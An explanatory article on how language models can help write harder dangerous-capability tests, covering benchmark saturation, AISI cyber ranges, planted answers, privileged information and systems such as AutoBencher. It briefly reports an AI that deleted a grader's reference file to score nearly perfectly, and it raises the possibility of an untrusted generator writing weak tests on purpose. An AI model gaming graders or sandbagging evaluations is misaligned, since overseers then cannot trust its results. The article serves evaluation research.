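# Using language models to write harder dangerous-capability tests for later models

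## Why human authors run short and what models are asked to write

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. AI developers and government institutes run these tests, often before a model's release, and use the results to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Models now pass many existing tests, and few people can write harder ones. One response is to have a current model write, or help write, the tasks that later models will face. The model that writes the tasks is the generator, and the model being tested is the target model. A generator's successor is a later and usually stronger model, often from the same developer.

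### From a feared harm to a test item

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with the decision that the evaluation's result will inform. The next step is a threat model, an explicit account of how harm would occur, including who acts, against what target, and with what help from the AI. In the paper's worked example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system onto the market and fears that it would let ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure. If the official worries only about developers who already work at the sites, testing the system for programming skill or knowledge of the plant would reveal little, because these insiders already have both. They lack the ability to move from one machine to others inside a network while running malicious code, so that is the capability to test. Finally, experts should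 set a threshold in advance. In the example, the system crosses it if its code spreads through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts.

Item writing starts only after that. An item is one question or task, with its instructions and its means of grading. The answer key is the answer, test program or rubric that the grader compares a response with. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. In capture-the-flag exercises, which security evaluators borrow from hacking competitions, the key is a hidden string of text (the flag), and a program can check whether the model has submitted it. WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, needs only a list of correct choices. Grading a laboratory plan several pages long requires a rubric and somebody able to apply it.

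Developers have used test results to argue that a model is safe because it cannot do dangerous things. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind such arguments: that a model which does not show a capability under test probably cannot cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see weaker precursors before a capability becomes dangerous. Both premises require tests that models can still fail, which evaluators lack once a model scores near the maximum on everything. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher quoted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, predicted that these arguments would stop working within a year.

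Passing a dangerous-capability test proves less than one might expect. Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) describes a series of increasingly demanding biology tests. Experts first wrote questions that a web search would not answer, and the best models of the time did as well as doctoral students who had an hour for each question. Those questions measured knowledge, but making a pathogen also takes practical skill, so the next test was troubleshooting laboratory procedures that had gone wrong, and the one after that would be mentoring novices in a real laboratory. Failure on any of these tests is reassuring, but when a model passes, people still argue about whether it is dangerous. Righetti would rather work backwards from a test that could justify very costly precautions: a randomised trial in which non-experts, with $50,000 each and perhaps three months, try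 to make a relatively harmless virus, half of them with an AI mentor. Either approach requires somebody to design much harder tests than those that already exist.

### How quickly tests wear out

Saturation is the point at which the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it across 60 text benchmarks, the standard sets of items on which developers compare models. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level observed on it. Their index takes the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, divides it by the standard error of that gap, and turns the ratio into a number between 0 and 1:

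$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

A value near 1 means the differences between the top five models' scores are within the noise. Akhtar and colleagues class values of 0.7 or more as high or very high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

The finding that 29 benchmarks, nearly half, are saturated depends a good deal on how the standard error is calculated. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute it as if each test had only the square root of its real number of items. For a benchmark of 400 items on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, treating it as 20 items gives a saturation index of 0.86, which is high, while using all 400 gives 0.05, which is low. In their own sensitivity check, using the full number of items hardly changed the ranking of the benchmarks (a rank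 correlation of 0.92) but left only 18% of them in the same category.

The comparison by type of author matters more for deciding who should write tests. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, although age differences between the groups make the comparison less clear. Keeping the items private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Larger tests held up better, partly because the standard error in the index shrinks as items are added. Fully synthetic benchmarks showed little saturation, but they are too recent for this to mean much yet. The study gives some support to having experts write tests and leaves open whether models should write them.

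These are general benchmarks. In dangerous-capability testing, the clearest recent case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that builds cyber ranges. AISI describes these as expert-built, simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved the hardest of them.

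The Zero Energy cyber range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps took five months to build it. Each model started with a computer on the network but no login for the company's domains, and had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password in the research domain. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the range to last much longer.

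The test conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts.
- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the software patches dated from before September 2026.
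- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations rely on.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the outer machines, a better starting position than the designers had intended.

Five months of specialist work produced a test that two models passed on every completed run. Their scores no longer distinguish them, though time and cost still do (GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429). This result does not show that the models could take over any well-run company.

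Some tests have room left. On FrontierCyber, a suite of attacks on real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records no success by either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra on challenges in the "Elite" class. Below that class the newer model gained ground quickly:

| Class of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
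| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. This may be chance if each class has few challenges. It may also mean that the designers' difficulty ratings only loosely predict how hard a challenge is for a model, which would make it harder to write items at a chosen level.

### Why authors are scarce

To write an item too hard for most experts, an author must be able to pose the problem, produce a correct answer key, and judge whether solving it would bring anyone closer to the harm in the threat model. A person can easily have one of these abilities without the others. A researcher can pose an open problem in her own field within a minute and have no idea of the answer, and a good puzzle-setter can write hard, correctly keyed tasks that are of no use to any attacker. An ordinary specialist could do all three while models were still weaker than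 that specialist. Once models catch up, the author has to come from the smaller group of people still ahead of them, which shrinks as models improve.

Money is a further obstacle, at least in cybersecurity. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a client who wanted a "hard mode" of a popular security benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against governments. Testers also told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, so a test item that takes months to prepare may be useful only briefly.

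One AI company dismissed Canal's concern, saying its model could find new vulnerabilities by itself on the open internet. If evaluators followed that suggestion, they would be building tests of models from live flaws that a model had found in other people's software.

### Three jobs for a model

Evaluators can ask a generator for three kinds of work. One harmless item illustrates all three. In it, the target model must fix a small program that miscalculates some of a library's late fees.

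Generating means writing a new item from scratch. The generator writes the fee program, puts a fault into it (say, counting the day of return twice), drafts the instructions and supplies a hidden test program that accepts only a correct repair. Because the generator chose the fault before writing the task, it already has the answer, called a planted solution, and doesn't have to search for it.

Varying means changing an existing item so that a memorised answer no longer works. For example, the library becomes a car park, the fees and dates change, and the generator recalculates the answer key. Gekker and colleagues recommend randomising such details to check that a model has learned the general method, but they warn that capable models may still recognise the original item. They consider an item new enough only if recognising its link to the old item is harder than solving the new one, which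 they concede is difficult to establish in practice.

Hardening means raising the difficulty of an item that has become too easy. The generator might spread the library fault across two files, each of which looks correct on its own, and remove the error message that used to point to it. Evaluators can also shorten the time limit, allow fewer attempts, or add distractions such as misleading names in the code.

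Some of these jobs demand more of the model than others. A variant of a human-written item keeps the original's link to the threat model and often most of its answer key, while a new item needs both from scratch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested models on the still larger task of designing whole evaluations.

### What a useful hard item must satisfy

Whoever writes it, a hard item is useful only if it meets five requirements.

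A test item has to be answerable with the tools and information supplied. Every model fails an impossible item, and because failure is the evidence for an inability argument, such an item makes a dangerous model look safe.

The answer key has to be correct, because a wrong key marks right answers as failures. Such errors are fairly common in published benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems of some kind, including answer errors, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they examined.

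The item has to be hard for the right reason. Gekker and colleagues point out that some cryptography challenges take human teams a long time only because a computer must try a great many keys. The idea behind the solution may be simple. Misleading names are a more debatable case. They lower the scores of current models, and real code is full of them, but if a later model learns to ignore them, the item becomes as easy as it was without them. An unforeseen shortcut can also make an item easier than its author believes, as the router did in Zero Energy.

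Each test item has to measure a skill that matters in the threat model. Evaluators have reused challenges from a student hacking competition, including one that amounts to finding a path through a maze stored in a neural network. Solving it shows some knowledge of computer science but no skill that an attacker would value.

Finally, the response has to be gradable. Gekker and colleagues describe an AI system whose score on a debugging task depended on its output matching the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, output nothing, and received a nearly perfect score. A pass-or-fail grade can instead understate a model's ability, because a model that carries out 90% of an attack but fails at the end scores zero.

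The requirements can conflict, as they did in Zero Energy. The range was easy to grade because AISI could compare the recovered password data with the real data. It was also closer to a real target than earlier ranges because AISI had planted no route through it. But without a planted route, the design didn't guarantee that the range could be solved. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have seen repeated failures and couldn't easily have told whether the model was too weak or the network was unbreakable.

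Having a model write the tests makes several of these requirements harder to meet. If the generator can write a task and its answer key, it can presumably solve the task, and a stronger successor probably can too. If the generator can't solve the task, it is unclear where a trustworthy key would come from. The generator will also miss some skills, methods and routes to harm, and a successor may be capable of exactly those. Scarce experts still have to check the items, so the method saves their time only if checking drafts, including the ones they reject, takes less time than writing good items themselves. In biology or cybersecurity, a realistic task with a correct answer key may itself be a set of instructions for doing harm, and a generator can produce these far faster than any human author.

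## Theory: how a model can set a task it cannot solve

The argument that a model cannot write useful tests for its own successor is short:

1. An item needs a correct answer key, and only somebody able to solve the item can supply one.
2. A generator is weaker than its successor, so it cannot solve the tasks that its successor would find hard.
3. Therefore a generator cannot write correct keys for tasks that its successor would find hard.

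If this is right, the method is circular. A generator's tests would measure later models only up to the level the generator had reached, and they would be close to saturation when its successor arrived. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) accepts that a model's own ability limits the difficulty of the questions it can write unaided.

It is roughly true that the generator is weaker than the target model, but a target that is better on average may still be worse at some things. A generator could in principle build a test from the target's lapses, but that test would reveal little about danger. Evaluators could also give the generator a month of computing time and the target an hour, and Li and colleagues suggest extra computing as one source of advantage. But attackers can buy computing time too, so a target's failure is only mildly reassuring if it happened because evaluators limited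 the target's computing time.

A model can supply an answer key without being able to solve the question from scratch, because writing a question together with its answer can take far less work than answering a question somebody else has set. In *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), models wrote problems for programming contests. About 4.2% of the problems were sound and could be solved by other models or people, but not by the model that wrote them. That share is small, and contest programming is unusually easy to check automatically, but the result shows that a model can set a sound problem it cannot solve. How far evaluators can widen the gap between what a model can set and what it can solve depends on where the generator gets its advantage.

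### Planting the answer first

A generator can choose the answer first and then build the task around it. For example, it can pick two large prime numbers, multiply them, and ask the target model to find the two primes from the product. Picking the primes is easy because a computer can quickly test whether a number is prime, and about one in 310 numbers of 135 digits is, so finding one takes a few hundred random tries on average. Multiplying two such primes by the school method takes 18,225 single-digit multiplications, which a computer can do in well under a thousandth of a second.

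Factoring the product of two primes is far harder than multiplying them. In September 2026, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) published the two 135-digit prime factors of a 270-digit challenge number, found with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The computation took ten days and used about 30 years of graphics-processor time, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Someone with no talent for number theory can therefore set a problem that defeats a far better mathematician, and can grade any response by multiplying the proposed factors.

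A generator can also plant a fault in software. Suppose a program of 40,000 lines rejects any message longer than 256 characters. The generator changes one comparison, so that the program accepts a message of 257 characters and crashes. It then runs both versions on such a message to confirm that only the altered copy fails. The target model must search the 40,000 lines of the altered copy for a way to crash it, whereas the generator needed only one edit and two runs. Li and colleagues mention a similar trick with the web, where it is easier to wander from page to page and note an obscure fact than to start from a question and find the page that answers it.

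Planting guarantees that an answer exists, which matters a good deal in safety testing. But the task may contain nothing that leads to that answer. For example, a generator could write down a random 40-digit number and ask the target to guess it, and the answer key would still be correct.

The opposite mistake is an unintended easy solution. Suppose the generator, instead of drawing its two primes independently, takes one prime and then the next one above it. The product looks as forbidding as any other, but a method that Pierre de Fermat described in the seventeenth century breaks it at once. Take 8051, whose factors are close together. Its square root is a little under 90, and 90² − 8051 = 49, which is 7². So

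$$8051 = 90^2 - 7^2 = (90-7)(90+7) = 83 \times 97.$$

The same first step works on a 270-digit product of neighbouring primes, so a task that seemed to need 30 years of processor time would take a moment. Code tasks have shortcuts too. If the original program is public, the target may be able to find the altered line by comparing the two versions.

Gekker and colleagues recommend identifying every output that would pass an item, so that evaluators can be confident no easier route exists. This is trivial for a multiple-choice question, but for a network of machines it may take as much skill as the attack itself. Shortcuts that evaluators miss make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is usually a less serious error than the false reassurance that an impossible item gives.

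Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. A fault made by a single edit sits in one place, whereas many serious flaws come from interactions between parts that each work as intended. A model could become very good at spotting one odd line and remain poor at finding flaws that involve several parts. The program may also contain real faults that nobody planted. If the target finds one, a grader that checks only for the planted fault will mark the result as a failure, even though the discovery is more worrying.

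It is also uncertain whether the hard direction will stay hard. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of factoring, as *New RSA number factored* explains. People trust that difficulty largely because decades of attempts have produced no fast method for ordinary computers. In September 2026, ordinary computers still could not factor RSA-2048, a number more than twice as long as the one Weis factored, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

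In a joint statement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that researchers testing unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the affected systems. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and told readers to assume that RSA was affected.

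If a successor can factor quickly, items built on factoring become easy for it. The test would still be valid, since a high score would be correct evidence of an alarming ability, but evaluators could no longer state in advance how hard their items are.

### Knowing something the target does not

A generator can also write questions it couldn't answer unaided if it has a document or tool that the target lacks. Li and colleagues call this privileged information. The generator reads the document, writes a question that the document answers, and copies the answer into the answer key. The target gets only the question. Reading an answer off a page is much easier than recalling it or working it out. On one set of economics questions by Li and colleagues, the best model's error rate was 32% when the generator had Wikipedia articles and zero when it wrote from memory.

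Unpublished records would be a better source for a dangerous-capability test than Wikipedia, which developers train models on. A software company's record of a security repair shows where the fault lay, so a generator holding that record can set the unrepaired version as a task. The fault occurred naturally, and the company's engineers have already confirmed the answer. A laboratory notebook might record that a yeast culture stopped growing and which change revived it. The generator could use this to write a troubleshooting question that it could not have answered without the notebook.

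In these cases somebody did solve the problem. The circularity argument is wrong only in its assumption that the solver must be the generator. The solver can be an engineer who was repairing a product and had no test in mind. The supply of items is then limited by how many records of such work exist and whether their owners will share them. An item also loses its value once its source becomes public and a later model trains on it.

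The meaning of a target's failure depends on what the target lacked. One sample question from Li and colleagues asks how far below normal a carbon isotope ratio lies in buried organic matter, a fact that a person either remembers or looks up. For their mathematics questions, the generator computed answers with Python libraries that the targets could not call. That is a reasonable way to test mental arithmetic, but an attacker would let the model use the libraries. An evaluator who withholds a tool needs some reason to think that attackers would lack it too.

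The privileged tool can also be inaccurate, which limits the generator's advantage. Li and colleagues could not reliably test languages with little training text, because the translation system that produced the questions and answer keys handled those languages poorly.

### Linking steps the generator can already do

A third method makes a hard task from easy ones by linking them, so that each step needs the result of the one before. If a model completes each step with probability $p$, and success at one step is independent of success at the others, it completes all $n$ steps with probability

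$$P = p^n.$$

If a model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, it completes all ten steps of a ten-step task with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. It therefore fails the task about two times in three, even though it usually gets each step right.

The generator would fail just as often if it attempted the finished task in one go, but it gets a correct key by building the chain one link at a time and checking each link before adding the next. If the check is reliable and the generator has three independent tries at each link, all three fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so it produces a complete ten-step key about 99% of the time.

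The target can also use this method wherever it can check its own progress. Real attacks often allow such checks, since an attacker can test a stolen password by trying to log in. The 35% figure therefore applies to a target that cannot tell when it has made a mistake. An agent that tests each result and retries after a failure may do nearly as well as the generator did.

Length is also a weak defence against improvement in the underlying steps:

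| Success at each step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

A successor that goes from 90% to 99% on single steps completes about 90% of ten-step tasks, and the generator would need about 105 steps to bring its success rate back down to 35%. Independence between steps is also a strong assumption. If a model either understands a particular network or does not, its successes cluster. In the extreme case, it completes every step on 90% of networks and none on the rest, so adding steps does not make the test harder.

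Even where the arithmetic holds, a long chain mostly tests reliability. A model that fails a ten-step task can still do each step nine times in ten, and may have learned everything an attacker needs from it. Reliability over many steps is essential for a model that attacks alone for hours, but it matters much less when a person working with the model can notice a failed step and ask again. Gekker and colleagues describe a security benchmark that reports both whether the model finishes the whole task unaided, which is relevant to autonomous attacks, and its average success on the parts, which is relevant to a model helping a person.

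Contest programming gives some evidence on how much difficulty recombination adds. Zhou and colleagues gave their generator existing problems to start from and found that it mostly combined known techniques and seldom produced a problem that needed a new idea. The new problems were on average 334 points harder than the originals, on a scale where 2,000 marks the top of the easy-to-medium range and 3,000 the start of very hard. The average increase was 498 points for problems that judges called novel and only 108 for the others. On these figures, most of the added difficulty came from new ideas rather than recombination, though later models may be more inventive than the ones available in 2025.

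### Tasks that need no key

A program can judge the results of some tasks without anybody knowing the answer beforehand. For example, the generator might ask for a version of a program that runs twice as fast and gives the same outputs, and write code that times the new version and compares its outputs with the original's. It can set this task without being able to achieve the speed-up, and without evidence that anyone can. AISI graded Zero Energy this way.

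In a useful intermediate case, a slow program checks a fast one. Suppose the task is to find the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers, skipping as many numbers as necessary. For a list of 20 numbers, a simple program can try all 1,048,576 selections and is unlikely to be wrong. It would never finish on a list of 100,000, so the target needs a cleverer method. The generator can write the simple program without knowing that method, and use it to grade the target's program on short lists.

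In AutoCode, the generator writes both a fast program and a slow one, and the system keeps a problem only if their answers match on every input the slow one can finish. This raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. Programs that agree on short lists may still disagree on long ones, so some wrong solutions pass the check.

A task without a known answer may be impossible, so a target's failure on it is ambiguous in a way that planting avoids. Evaluators can combine the two methods by planting one route, which guarantees that the task is possible, and grading only the outcome, so that any other route also counts. A target that finds a real fault instead of the planted one would then also get credit.

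All of this depends on a check that is cheap, quick and difficult to fool, and much of biology lacks one. A generator can take a working procedure for growing yeast and raise the temperature by three degrees, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the change ruins the culture, because many procedures tolerate small changes. A programmer can run both versions of a program in seconds, while a biologist needs days, materials and several repeats, because cultures also fail for unrelated reasons. If the procedure involves a dangerous pathogen, running it may be exactly what the evaluators want to prevent.

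Evaluators can check the parts of biology done on a computer, such as analysing genetic sequences, much more easily than laboratory work. For laboratory work they rely on experts who judge a plan on paper, and there the circularity argument mostly applies again, since the answer key is only as good as the judge's understanding of the problem. Unpublished laboratory records help, but each one covers a single experiment. An organisation that relies on generated items will therefore tend to accumulate many hard tests of programming and few of laboratory skill, regardless of which is more dangerous.

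### Difficulty and relevance

A task is difficult if solvers often fail at it. It is relevant if success would bring somebody closer to the harm in the threat model. Planting, privileged information, linked steps and automatic checking all help a generator write difficult tasks that evaluators can grade, but none of them makes a task relevant.

Somebody who wants to shut down a waterworks may get further with a convincing email to an employee, which a model can easily write, than by factoring a 270-digit number, which is very difficult. Gekker and colleagues advise looking for capabilities that remove a bottleneck for the attacker, handle the hardest part of the work, or let the attacker operate on a much larger scale. Identifying these capabilities takes knowledge of attackers and targets, which a generator does not gain by making its puzzles harder.

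Searching for difficult questions can even make a test less relevant. A generator that looks for questions models get wrong can succeed by asking about obscure dates or using misleading wording. Li and colleagues limited their search to topics that met an outside standard of importance, such as Wikipedia articles with at least 500,000 views. Page views may be an adequate measure for general knowledge, but there is no comparable count of how useful a topic would be to an attacker.

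The closest evidence on whether a model can judge relevance is discouraging. Zhou and colleagues had expert problem-setters and OpenAI's o3 rate the quality of generated contest problems, and found a correlation of only 0.07 between their ratings. The experts agreed with one another quite well (0.71), as did o3 and another OpenAI model (0.72), so two models can agree on a rating that experts would reject. Contest quality is different from relevance to a threat, and o3 is now an old model, so it remains unclear whether current models can judge relevance. The result is still a good reason to compare a model's ratings with those of experts before relying on them.

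### Known gaps and blind spots

A known gap is a skill that the generator lacks and that either it or its supervisors can identify. For example, evaluators may know that their generator is poor at attacking the software inside mobile phones. They can have it plant faults in that software anyway, give it records of past repairs, or hire a specialist to write the test items for that skill.

A blind spot is a skill, method or route to harm that the generator does not identify as something to test. Planting does not help, because the generator cannot plant a kind of fault it has not identified. A list of known attacks can omit weaknesses like the cryptographic ones disclosed in December, which, according to Anthropic, had always been there in the mathematics. An evaluator listing ways to read encrypted traffic a year earlier would have had no particular reason to include them, and a test drawn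 from that list would have given no credit to a model that could find them.

Some of the methods reduce blind spots. Records of real incidents contain attacks that a generator would not have invented. Grading by outcome gives credit for routes that nobody foresaw, but somebody still has to choose the outcome. For example, a cyber range where the goal is to retrieve a stored password will not show whether a model can persuade an administrator to reveal it over the phone.

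Gekker and colleagues advise varying the type of flaw, the setting and the programming language across a set of tests, in case models improve unexpectedly in one area. They also advise letting the tests overlap, so that one mistaken assumption does less damage. They ask how evaluators could verify that a set contains enough similar challenges to conclude that a model that fails them all cannot find other flaws of the same type. If the set leaves out a type of flaw, failing any number of tests would not show whether a model can find flaws of that type.

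A generator that its developers cannot trust might also write weak tests on purpose, and these could look much like the product of an unintentional blind spot. Li and colleagues suggest pooling tests written by different developers' models, mainly to keep the combined test from favouring one model family, which is a bias that experimenters can measure. Pooling should also uncover some blind spots, but probably fewer than one would expect from the number of models, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

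## System demonstrations: models that write and harden test questions

Researchers have built several systems that write test questions on ordinary subjects such as history, contract law, online shopping and mathematics. These questions are not hazardous, so the designers could publish samples, along with measurements of how hard the questions were and how often the answer keys were right.

### Questions about what a model tends to say

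In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) used language models to write 154 sets of test questions about personality, religion, politics and stated wishes for power or self-preservation. The questions tested a model's tendencies rather than its abilities.

To make a set, the team picked a trait, such as being agreeable, and had a model write 5,000 statements that a person with that trait would agree with and other people would not. With a second prompt, the model wrote 5,000 statements that the person would reject. This is a very simple form of planting, because the label is set before the statement is written. Another model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, then estimated how likely each label was to be correct, and the team kept the statements with the highest estimates, up to 500 of each kind. In the finished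 test, the target model answers whether it would say each statement.

Crowdworkers checked at least 100 items from each set, with three people per item. Across the 133 sets made this way, they rated relevance at 4.4 out of 5 on average. A majority agreed with the label for 95.5% of items and found the correct label unambiguous for 94.5%.

These figures are good, but they don't carry over to tests of ability. Crowdworkers could judge the labels because anyone can tell whether an agreeable person would say something kind. The filter is a bigger problem, because in a test of ability it would throw out the hard items first. It kept the items whose labels the second model was most confident in, and the crowdworkers noticed that many of these expressed the trait in a strong, obvious form. Perez and colleagues expected their method to be less useful for testing capabilities, since the author of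 such a test often has to know the answers. Their models already wrote poor items about subjects they understood badly, such as cryptography.

An item can also be correctly labeled but useless. When the team wanted statements that someone who shares the philosopher Derek Parfit's beliefs would reject, one result was "I support slavery", which Parfit would have rejected, but so would nearly everyone else.

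More complicated items took more human work. Winogender is a set of 60 hand-written sentences that tests whether a model links occupations with a gender. The models couldn't reliably write valid sentences like these in one step, so researchers spent 40 hours designing a series of writing and filtering steps. The result was 3,000 sentences that met each of five requirements at least 97% of the time. Their results on gender bias were much the same as those from the original 60, with smaller margins of error. Forty hours is little time for 3,000 items, but those hours went into the filters, which the researchers could write only because the requirements were easy to state.

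Later critics were less satisfied than the crowdworkers. In *Can we rely on model-written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, a project for a 2024 course, Dev found faults in structure and formatting, invented content, and a distinctive style that can change how models respond. A developer might release an unsafe model because a flawed test gave a reassuring result. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* examines the part of the Perez collection that deals with risks from advanced AI, and estimates that 45% of the safety benchmarks in one public database contain model-written items. Both judgments of quality can be right, because the crowdworkers rated items one at a time, and a shared style or repeated formatting error only becomes visible when someone looks at hundreds together.

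### Searching for topics that models get wrong

With AutoBencher, Li and colleagues moved from opinions to knowledge and skill. They began by writing down, as a formula, what they wanted from a test. Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, so a test on which the best model scores 68% has a difficulty of 0.32. Separation is the average distance of the models' scores from their mean. Novelty measures how far the test changes the ranking of models: a regression predicts each model's score from its scores on existing tests, and novelty is one minus the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores. The system looks for the topic $c$ with the highest total,

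$$J(c) = \text{novelty} + \beta_1 \cdot \text{difficulty} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{separation},$$

with $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 10$, because the separation figures are much smaller than the others. Topics must also pass a test of importance, such as the threshold of Wikipedia page views.

The search then goes as follows:

1. The generator, a version of GPT-4 Turbo from January 2024, proposes five topics within a subject, for instance the timeline of the Industrial Revolution.
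2. The system drops topics that are not important enough.
3. For each remaining topic, the generator writes about 50 questions and answers with the help of privileged information (Wikipedia articles or a mathematics library).
4. A cheaper target model answers the questions without that help.
5. The generator receives the list of topics with the target's score on each, and proposes five more that it expects to be harder.
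6. After eight rounds, the system tests 17 models on the questions it has collected, computes $J$ for every topic, and writes a few hundred more questions on the winner.

A run costs about $15. Grading the answers of all 17 models adds roughly $45. The error rates of the best model on existing human-written tests and on the generated ones were:

| Subject | Human-written tests | AutoBencher without feedback on earlier topics | AutoBencher |
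|---|---|---|---|
| History | 10% | 26% | 44% |
| Economics | 6% | 21% | 32% |
| Science | 40% | 14% | 48% |
| Mathematics | 39% | not reported | 51% |
| Questions in several languages | 61% | not reported | 11% |

Li and colleagues report an overall gain in difficulty of 22%, which is about the average for history, economics and science. They also say the improvement held in every subject, but the last row contradicts this unless the two figures are misprinted.

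The feedback in step 5 made a large difference, especially in science. Without it, the generator tended to suggest well-known topics, and its science questions were much easier than the human-written ones. People also wrote their own questions on the topics AutoBencher had found, and these were harder than the existing tests too, so much of the gain came from the choice of topic. This may be the paper's most useful result for an organisation short of experts, because it suggests having a model find promising topics and people write the questions.

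The questions may not have been hard in an interesting way, because the target models had to answer immediately, without written working. One sample from the mathematics set asks for the probability of drawing an odd number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and then an even number from 2, 4, 6 and 8. The answer is 1, because the first set has only odd numbers and the second only even ones. The question was supposed to be about the probability of two dependent events, but these draws are independent. A model that fails such questions under these conditions may have no trouble once it can write out a few lines of reasoning.

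Human checkers found errors in about 5% of the answer keys, with a rate of 3% in mathematics and economics and around 7% in history and science. Doctoral students checked the mathematics. For the other subjects, crowdworkers compared each answer with a paragraph that GPT-4 Turbo had picked from the source Wikipedia article, so the figure mostly measures disagreement with Wikipedia. It would miss a question with several good answers. In one sample question, the model must name a by-product of Henry Ford's decision to raise wages, and the key is that the workers could now afford to be customers. "Fewer workers quit" would also be right, but the grader, also GPT-4 Turbo, might well mark it wrong.

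### Aiming questions at a model's own mistakes

AutoBencher's generator receives only a score for each topic. In *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) gave their generator the target's answers and the reasoning behind them.

The target model first answers an existing test and writes out its reasoning. The generator gets a sample of questions that the target answered correctly and incorrectly, and writes a short hypothesis about the target's weakness, for example that it mishandles contract clauses with several nested exceptions. It then writes a new multiple-choice question to test the hypothesis. A strong verifier model, usually Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1, checks whether the question is valid, difficult and on topic, and rejects 40% to 70% of drafts, depending on the subject. A program compares each new question's meaning with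 that of the old ones and drops close matches, which removes another 20% to 50%. The generator receives the outcome and tries again.

On questions about merger agreements, telling the generator which questions the target had got wrong made the new questions considerably harder, and the effect grew until the generator had seen 16 to 32 examples. Including the target's reasoning made them harder still, though it made no difference on questions about popular misconceptions. A run with 40 questions takes around a million input tokens (words or parts of words) and 10,000 output tokens, so this method is also cheap to run.

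Brown and colleagues also tried having the generator check its own questions, but saw no noticeable improvement. The system therefore depends on a separate verifier, which in most of the experiments was at least as capable as the generator. An evaluator who already uses the best available model as the generator has no stronger model to verify its questions.

In the human check, 20 people reviewed only 20 questions about misconceptions. The majority agreed with o1's verdict every time, but individual raters agreed with one another just 71% of the time on average. Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. A question with two defensible answers can still get through, as one published example shows. It asks for the actual shape of a falling raindrop, and the options include a hamburger bun and "different shapes". Small drops are nearly round, and larger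 ones flatten into something like a bun.

The same system can also test forecasting, and there it needs no answer key. The generator picks two events and asks the target for three probabilities: that A happens, that B happens if A does, and that both happen. By the rules of probability,

$$P(A) \times P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B).$$

If the target model gives a 50% chance of rain, a 40% chance that a match is cancelled if it rains, and a 35% chance of both, its forecasts are inconsistent. The chance of both should be 20% (40% of 50%). The generator can detect this without any information about the weather. Even a generator weaker than the target can expose such inconsistencies, though a stronger one exposes more. GPT-4o's inconsistency score was 0.33 on forecasting questions written by Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model, and 0.62 on questions written by DeepSeek-R1.

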